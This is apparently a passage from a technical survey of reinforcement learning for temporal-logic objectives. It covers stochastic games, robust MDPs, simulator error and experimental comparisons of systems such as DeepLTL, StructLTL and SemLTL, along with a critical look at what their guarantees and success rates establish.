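In a stochastic game, two players, Max and Min, control different states of the same environment. Max tries to maximize the probability of satisfying the specification, and Min tries to minimize it. The value of the game is the satisfaction probability that Max can guarantee whatever policy Min uses.

In the earlier example $\mathsf{FG}a \vee \mathsf{FG}b$, an opponent can wait until a good-for-MDPs automaton commits to one label and then switch to the other. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses deterministic parity automata for these games, and Max wins a run if its highest recurring priority is odd.

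A deterministic automaton has no nondeterminism for the opponent to exploit, but a single sink is no longer enough. Hahn and colleagues use an accepting sink and a rejecting one. If the priorities are $0,\ldots,k-1$, a transition with priority $i$ leads to a sink with probability $\varepsilon^{k-i}$, the accepting one if $i$ is odd and the rejecting one if $i$ is even. A transition is thus $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely to end the run as one with the next lower priority, so for small $\varepsilon$ the highest recurring priority almost always decides the outcome.

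How small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on the environment. For example, with $k = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a run that alternates between priorities 1 and 2, which Max should lose, ends in the accepting sink with a probability of only about 1%. If priority 2 occurs only once every 1,000 steps, that probability rises to about 91%, although Max should still lose.

Hahn and colleagues prove that the value of the game with sinks approaches the value of the original game as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the optimal deterministic memoryless policies for the game with sinks are also optimal for the original one. These policies can be learned with minimax-Q, a version of Q-learning that takes the maximum over actions in Max's states and the minimum in Min's. Minimax-Q converges even without a discount factor because every run reaches a sink with probability 1, whatever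 the players do. Max's learned policy then guarantees the value of the game against every opponent, including those absent from training. The learner must still try all of Min's actions during training, because convergence requires it to keep updating every table entry.

Many priorities make learning slow. With six priorities and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a run in which only priority 1 occurs takes 10 billion steps on average to reach a sink. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2021) therefore arranges the game in levels. The run starts with few priorities and moves up a level only if higher ones keep occurring. This method also converges to a policy that maximises the worst-case satisfaction probability, again only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* starts from deterministic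 Rabin automata instead, and its learning algorithm does not require the set of possible transitions as input.

### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces the single distribution over next states with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions for each state $s$ and action $a$. After the agent has acted, an adversarial environment picks any distribution from the set. The value is

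$$\sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{\tau}\,\Pr{}^{\pi,\tau}(\varphi),$$

where $\tau$ is the policy of the environment. In Environment B, suppose the probability $e$ of falling out of the "leaky" loop may be anything from 0 to 0.001. In the worst case, the agent eventually falls out with probability 1, so "leaky" has a guaranteed satisfaction probability of 0. The robust choice is "coin", with 0.5.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, compute such values exactly for uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities. They prove that the agent and the environment both have deterministic memoryless optimal policies, so the environment gains nothing by varying the probabilities over time.

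If the agent's policy is fixed, their algorithm finds its worst-case satisfaction probability in polynomial time. It looks for sets of states in which the environment can keep the run forever. If the highest priority in such a set violates the specification, the environment wins there. Otherwise the algorithm removes the states with that priority and searches the rest. A linear program then computes the environment's highest probability of steering the run into a set where it wins. To find an optimal policy for the agent, they alternate between evaluating the policy this way and improving it.

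The problem is much harder if the agent sees only part of the state. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, prove that, for omega-regular objectives, robust partially observable MDPs and partially observable stochastic games can be translated into each other in polynomial time, so known results about the games also apply to the MDPs. The table gives the results when the environment sees the full state.

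| Can the agent guarantee the objective ... | Agent sees everything, any omega-regular objective | Partial view, safety | Partial view, reachability or Büchi | Partial view, any omega-regular objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on every possible run? | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| with probability 1? | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
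| with probability arbitrarily close to 1? | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| with at least a given probability? | NP ∩ coNP | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

"NP ∩ coNP" means that a short certificate can confirm either answer, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem. "EXPTIME-complete" problems need exponential time in the worst case, and no algorithm can correctly answer every case of an "undecidable" problem. If the environment also has only a partial view, it is an open question whether an algorithm can decide reachability and Büchi objectives with probability 1.

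The algorithms in these 2026 results take the uncertainty set as input and do not learn from samples of an unknown environment. Latha and colleagues mention model-free learners for robust MDPs with reward objectives, but note that these learners have no guarantee of correctness.

### A transition missing from the simulator

A learner trained in a simulator can at best find the optimal policy for the simulator. Suppose the simulator for Environment B has $e = 0$, but the true value is 0.001. In the simulator, "leaky" satisfies $\mathsf{GF}g$ with probability 1 and "coin" with probability 0.5, so a correct learner chooses "leaky". In reality, the agent is still in the loop after $n$ steps with probability $0.999^n$, which is 0.90 after 100 steps, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. The probability of staying forever is 0, so "leaky" satisfies the objective with probability 0, while "coin"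 would still have satisfied it with probability 0.5. More training in the simulator cannot reveal the mistake, because the agent never leaves the loop there.

A missing transition can also make a good action look useless. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, one action succeeds with probability 0.5, and another gives the agent unlimited attempts to return to its target, each with success probability $\beta$. If the simulator has $\beta = 0$, the agent chooses the first action, although the second succeeds with probability 1 for every positive $\beta$.

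The user can still bound the simulator's error over a limited number of steps. If the simulator's probability of moving to any set of states in one step is always within $\eta$ of the true probability, its probability of any event within the first $H$ steps is within $H\eta$ of the true one. For $\eta = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the error is at most 0.1.

Claims about infinite runs require further assumptions. If the simulator has exactly the same possible transitions as reality, a finite-memory policy that succeeds with probability 1 in the simulator also does so in reality, because this depends only on which transitions are possible. For other policies, the satisfaction probability is off by at most $\eta$ times the average number of steps that a run in the simulator takes to settle. If the simulator's possible transitions may be wrong, the user can specify an uncertainty set and compute the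 policy's worst-case satisfaction probability with the method of Asadi and colleagues. The set must allow for transitions that the simulator lacks, because "leaky" still gets a value of 1 if only the simulator's non-zero probabilities vary.

Tests on the real robot can put an upper limit on $e$. After 3,000 steps in the loop without a fall, the user can be 95% confident that $e$ is below 0.001. If so, the robot will stay in the loop for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.9. But a claim about the infinite run would require $e$ to be exactly 0, and no finite number of tests can show that.

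## What experiments show, from small tables to neural networks

When an environment is small enough to write down in full, an experimenter can hide the model from the learner, then use it to compute the exact probability that the learned policy satisfies the specification, rather than relying on test runs. The early experiments worked this way. Later ones moved to simulated robots and neural networks, where no such check exists.

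### Small models and a model checker

Hahn and colleagues (2018) ran Q-learning with the sink on 21 models with 3 to 122 states. On every model, the highest satisfaction probability that the learner found matched the one computed by a model checker, a program that works from the full model. In 19 of the models the best probability is 1, so in theory every $\zeta$ ranks the optimal policies first. Only the other two, with best probabilities of 0.5 and 0.823, could test whether $\zeta$ was above its threshold.

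One of the 19, called "deferred", is the earlier example with two chains, where the bad chain has many accepting transitions but leads to a dead end. The learner had 20,000 episodes of 80 steps for each value of $\zeta$. As $\zeta$ rose, the success probability of the learned policy jumped straight from 0.5 to 1, because the final policy randomises only between actions with practically equal values. At the jump, the learner still greatly overestimated the value of the bad chain, and its estimate fell to the true value of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

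Hahn and colleagues built the software *Mungojerrie* for such tests. It reads a model and an automaton, and lets the learner act on their product one step at a time without constructing the product in advance. After training, the check takes three steps:

- The software fixes the learned action in every product state, which leaves a Markov chain.
- The model checker finds the components where a run can settle and determines which of them are accepting.
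- It solves a system of linear equations for the probability of reaching an accepting one.

The model checker can also compute the highest probability with which any policy satisfies the specification. The learner's loss is this probability minus the learned policy's. The check does not use the rewards, so it detects an unfaithful reward scheme just as well as unfinished training.

A gambling example is small enough to verify by hand. A gambler starts with 5 units, makes fair bets, and wants to reach 7 units without dropping to 1 unit more than once. Fair bets keep her expected wealth at 5, so no policy can reach 7 with probability above 5/7. The learned policy achieves 5/7 by choosing bets that never leave her with 1 unit.

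### Why learning stalls

Even on small models, three practical problems can prevent a learner from finding a good policy.

The first is that rewards arrive late. In an example from a 2025 paper by Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, discussed below, a cart must balance several requirements at once. The automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition gives a reward. Until the agent happens to take that transition, it has no reward signal to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

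The second problem is that training episodes must end, although the specification concerns infinite runs. Suppose an agent satisfies $\mathsf{GF}g$ by seeing $g$ every second step, with $\zeta = 0.99$ and episodes of 80 steps. It reaches the sink within the episode with probability $1-0.99^{40}$, or about 0.33. A learner that counted the other episodes as failures would rate this perfect policy at 0.33. Q-learning avoids this mistake if it treats the cutoff as an interruption and updates from the next state's table entry as usual. But it still cannot learn about anything more than 80 steps from where its episodes start.

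The third problem is wrong jumps in the automaton. For $\mathsf{FG}y$, an agent that jumps before it reaches $y$ can no longer succeed. If $y$ is ten steps away and an untrained agent jumps with probability 1/2 at each step, it reaches $y$ before it jumps in only about one episode in 1,000.

*Mungojerrie* includes a test of this effect with two automata for $\mathsf{FG}x \vee \mathsf{GF}y$. Chance determines which of two long chains the agent enters. In one it sees mostly $x$ for a while and then only $y$, and in the other the order is reversed. One automaton biases the agent toward committing to $x$ early in the first chain. After 2,000 episodes, most policies learned with this automaton satisfied the specification with probability 0.5. With the other automaton, Q-learning reliably reached probability 1.

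### Updating every automaton state from one step

Replaying each observed step from every automaton state also helps an agent that has jumped too early. Suppose it jumps before reaching $y$, then walks there and stays. The learner can replay the same steps as if the agent had not yet jumped, or had jumped on arrival, and so learn that a well-timed jump leads to reward.

Voloshin and colleagues report that their version of this replay improved performance in finite and continuous environments, with Q-learning and policy gradients. In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023), Daqian Shao and Marta Kwiatkowska independently proposed a version for Q-learning called counterfactual imagining. This version changes only a few lines of the algorithm and also works with other reward schemes on the product.

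The replay keeps Q-learning's convergence guarantee. Each imagined step combines a real environment transition with a known automaton transition, so it is a valid sample from the product. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use samples from any policy. Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, tests the method on a probabilistic gate, a frozen lake and an office, and claims better sample efficiency than existing methods.

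With a 25-state automaton, each environment step yields 25 updates instead of one. But the computation per step grows by the same factor, and replay provides no information about parts of the environment the agent has never visited.

### Gradients through a simulator

A finite table can't list every state of a robot with continuous positions and speeds, so the learner adjusts the parameters of a neural network instead. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, use a simulator that can compute how a small change in an action would change the next state. The learner can follow these derivatives towards higher reward only if the reward changes smoothly, but rewards from an automaton change abruptly.

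They therefore soften the labels. Suppose a proposition $a$ holds when some measurement $g(s)$ is positive, such as the distance to the edge of a forbidden area. Instead of true or false, it now gets the probability

$$\Pr(a \in L(s)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(s)}} .$$

The automaton then has a probability of being in each state, and jumps get probabilities too. The reward is $1-\gamma_B$ times the total probability of the accepting states. This is a smooth version of the earlier scheme with two discount factors.

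In their parking example, a car starts at 10 m/s and must stop in a parking area between 10 and 20 metres ahead without touching the grass beyond it. With constant braking at $a$ m/s², it stops after $50/a$ metres, so it succeeds exactly when $a$ is between 2.5 and 5. Outside this range the original reward is almost flat, and noise in the usual gradient estimates can lead the learner in the wrong direction. Derivatives from the simulator are much less noisy.

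In the main experiments, four simulated robots had to always stay within a safety limit, keep returning to a desired region, and reach two targets in order. Bozkurt and colleagues compared two algorithms that use simulator derivatives with PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms that do not, over 100 million steps and five random seeds. The values are average returns between 0 and 1.

| Robot | With simulator derivatives | PPO | SAC |
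|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | one seed learned nothing useful | no seed learned anything useful |
| Hopper | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | converged, but needed all 100 million | one seed got stuck |
| Cheetah | above 0.9 | settled on a worse policy | got stuck |
| Ant | near-optimal, quickly | settled on a worse policy | settled on a worse policy |

Two further tests suggest that the smooth rewards caused the improvement. When the derivative-based algorithms used the original rewards, they mostly did worse than PPO and SAC. With simpler formulas, all four algorithms succeeded on every robot, so the robots were not the obstacle.

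The returns are only a proxy for satisfaction probabilities, and the soft labels make the proxy less reliable. Suppose $g$ never holds but its soft label always has probability 0.01. The specification $\mathsf{GF}g$ then has satisfaction probability 0. With $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$, however, the smooth return is

$$\frac{0.01\,(1-\gamma_B)}{1-0.01\,\gamma_B-0.99\,\gamma} \approx 0.91,$$

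because tiny probabilities of success add up over a long run. Bozkurt and colleagues state a theorem that limits the difference between the smooth and the original return, but for these numbers its limit is 0.5, so this example contradicts it. Even as stated, the limit approaches 1 as $\gamma_B$ approaches 1, unless the labels become sharper at the same time. A footnote requires the soft labels to be exactly 0 or 1 beyond certain thresholds and relies on numerical overflow to ensure this, which depends on the scale of the measurements.

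### One network for many formulas

All the methods described so far train a new policy for each formula. In *DeepLTL* (2024), Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate train one network that can carry out formulas not used in training, including formulas about infinite behaviour. A new formula's automaton has states that did not appear in training, so the network's input is a description of what to do next instead of a state number.

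The description is a sequence of label sets to reach and label sets to avoid. Given a new formula, the program builds its limit-deterministic automaton and lists the paths that lead to an accepting cycle. A second network estimates which path the agent is most likely to complete. The policy follows that path until the automaton state changes, and then the program chooses again.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label sets with short logical formulas. With four propositions $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the formula "$a$ but not $c$" covers four label sets, and a network that takes the formula as input can reuse what it has learned about $a$ and $c$ separately. The paper's system, StructLTL, also takes later subgoals into account.

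They tested it in two simulated environments with continuous movement. In ZoneEnv-NM, a robot moves between coloured zones, and all green zones disappear once it enters a purple one. In WarehouseEnv, a robot carries crates and vases between regions. They compared it with DeepLTL; LTL2Action, which feeds the formula itself to the network; and GenZ-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time. Each success rate comes from 10 training runs with 512 test episodes each. The table gives the average success rate over the tasks that a robot can complete in finite time, with the lowest and highest task rates in brackets.

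| System | ZoneEnv-NM, 8 tasks | WarehouseEnv, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.49 (0.18–0.91) | 0.41 (0.06–0.98) |
| GenZ-LTL, general version | 0.77 (0.50–0.99) | 0.75 (0.06–0.99) |
| GenZ-LTL, with hand-designed observations | 0.81 (0.49–1.00) | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 0.89 (0.78–0.96) | 0.77 (0.52–0.99) |
| StructLTL | 0.95 (0.92–0.99) | 0.93 (0.80–0.99) |

In ZoneEnv-NM, GenZ-LTL did worst on the three tasks that require planning ahead, with success rates of at most 0.65. StructLTL also generalized to conjunctions of three propositions after training on conjunctions of at most two, with success rates between 0.77 and 0.97, compared with 0.04 to 0.78 for DeepLTL.

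DeepLTL must also build the whole automaton and list its accepting paths before the agent can act. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a translation in which each automaton state carries the formulas that remain to be satisfied. Its system, SemLTL, creates a state only when the agent reaches it and describes the state to the network through these formulas. One feature uses a score for the formula to measure how much each label would help. The formula $\mathsf{F}r \wedge \mathsf{FG}y$ scores 0.25, since one of the four ways to assign true or false to its two parts satisfies it. After the agent sees $r$, only $\mathsf{FG}y$ remains and the score rises to 0.5. The score is crude, since the contradiction $\mathsf{F}r \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg r$ also gets 0.25.

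Abate and colleagues tested in LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with randomly placed letters, and in a version of the coloured zones with eight colours, using five training runs and 500 test episodes for each. On simple finite tasks in LetterWorld, SemLTL and DeepLTL both succeeded in 98% of episodes and LTL2Action in 67%. On a family of tasks whose automata had 1,072 states on average, SemLTL succeeded in 91% and LTL2Action in 12%, while DeepLTL failed to choose an action within 600 seconds. SemLTL built only about seven automaton states per episode. The doubly exponential worst case for automaton size therefore matters less if the agent needs only a small part of the automaton.

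In harder environments an agent may never complete even one subgoal by chance. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, add a reward for getting closer to the current subgoal, such as the distance between a robot's gripper and the cube it should pick up. If $\Phi(x)$ measures this closeness in product state $x$, the extra reward for a step from $x$ to $x'$ is $\gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$. Over an infinite run, these rewards add up to

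$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t)\big) = -\Phi(x_0),$$

which is the same for every policy, so the extra reward guides exploration without changing which policies are optimal. If the run terminates early, $\Phi$ must be 0 in the last state, or a leftover term would favour some policies.

The extra reward raised success rates on finite tasks with a robot arm from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%, but made little difference in two simpler environments. It cannot repair an unfaithful reward scheme, because it preserves that scheme's optimal policies, including the wrong ones.

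Jackermeier and Abate are among the authors of all four systems, so none of these comparisons is an independent test.

### Scoring infinite tasks on finite runs

For tasks that never end, Jackermeier et al. count how many accepting cycles of the automaton the agent completes in 1,000 steps. Abate et al. and Cloete et al. count visits to accepting states, which is nearly the same.

StructLTL completed the most cycles on 16 of its 18 infinite tasks. It averaged 4.55 cycles to DeepLTL's 2.43 on one task, and 646 to DeepLTL's 563 on another. Counts in the hundreds are to be expected on persistence tasks, where every step in the right place completes a cycle.

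These counts measure frequency, so in Environment A they would wrongly rank "risky", with an average of about 600, above "steady", with about 500. An average of three cycles could come from an agent that always completes three, or from one that completes six in half its runs and none in the others. A higher count may well mean a better policy, but it does not estimate the satisfaction probability. The share of runs in which the agent was still completing cycles near the end would be closer to what the formula requires.

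### Which premises fail

The guarantees from the earlier sections do not carry over to these neural systems, for several reasons.

The proofs assume finitely many states. The threshold theorem for the sink, for example, relies on a positive gap between the best and the second-best policy. A robot with continuous speeds has infinitely many policies, and their satisfaction probabilities can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, so there may be no such gap.

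The theorems also concern policies that maximise the reward exactly. Neural networks rarely find such policies, as SAC's stuck training runs show, and a nearly maximal reward guarantees little. In Environment B, a policy with satisfaction probability 0 had a sink value of 0.91. Some of the neural systems also use rewards that are not faithful. SemLTL gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state, and Abate and colleagues acknowledge that discounting such rewards introduces a bias that more careful schemes correct. Training for many formulas is a further compromise, because it aims to maximise the average satisfaction probability, and a network of limited size can raise this average by neglecting a difficult formula.

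Finally, every method so far assumes correct labels. In a simulator, the robot's exact position shows whether it is in the stairwell, but a real robot must infer this from a camera or another sensor. Even rare errors can completely change the value of an infinite objective. If the sensor falsely reports the stairwell once in 10,000 steps, about 10% of safe runs will appear to violate $\mathsf{G}\neg b$ within 1,000 steps, and eventually all of them will. If it falsely reports the charger at the same rate, a robot that never charges will appear to satisfy $\mathsf{GF}g$ with probability 1. Abate and colleagues leave unknown labelling functions to future work, and Cloete and colleagues do the same for uncertain and learned ones.

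### What a success rate establishes

When a robot can complete a task in finite time, each successful test run proves that the run satisfied the formula, if the labels are correct. A run that reaches the time limit counts as a failure, even though it might have succeeded later. Apart from sampling error, the success rate is therefore a lower bound on the policy's satisfaction probability in the test environment. If all 512 test episodes of one policy succeed, the user can be 95% confident that the policy fails in less than 0.6% of runs.

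However, the published rates are averages over several training runs, and a user deploys only one of the resulting policies. On one warehouse task, DeepLTL's average of 0.58 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.81, which suggests that some of its ten policies were much better than others. A user would have to test the chosen policy separately.

A finite test of a safety or recurrence objective supports a claim about the infinite run only with further knowledge, such as the recurrence time that Perez and colleagues use. The test labels should also come from a source other than the robot's own sensor, because if the sensor never recognises one corner of the stairwell, a success rate based on its labels will not show that the robot walks through that corner.

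A success rate also does not show how much better another policy could be. In the small frozen-lake model from 2018, model checking showed that the best policy succeeds with probability 0.823, so a success rate of 0.82 would be essentially optimal. StructLTL's lowest success rate in the warehouse was 0.80. On the same task, DeepLTL reached 0.88 and GenZ-LTL 0.93, so a better policy exists, but the optimum is unknown because there is no model to check.
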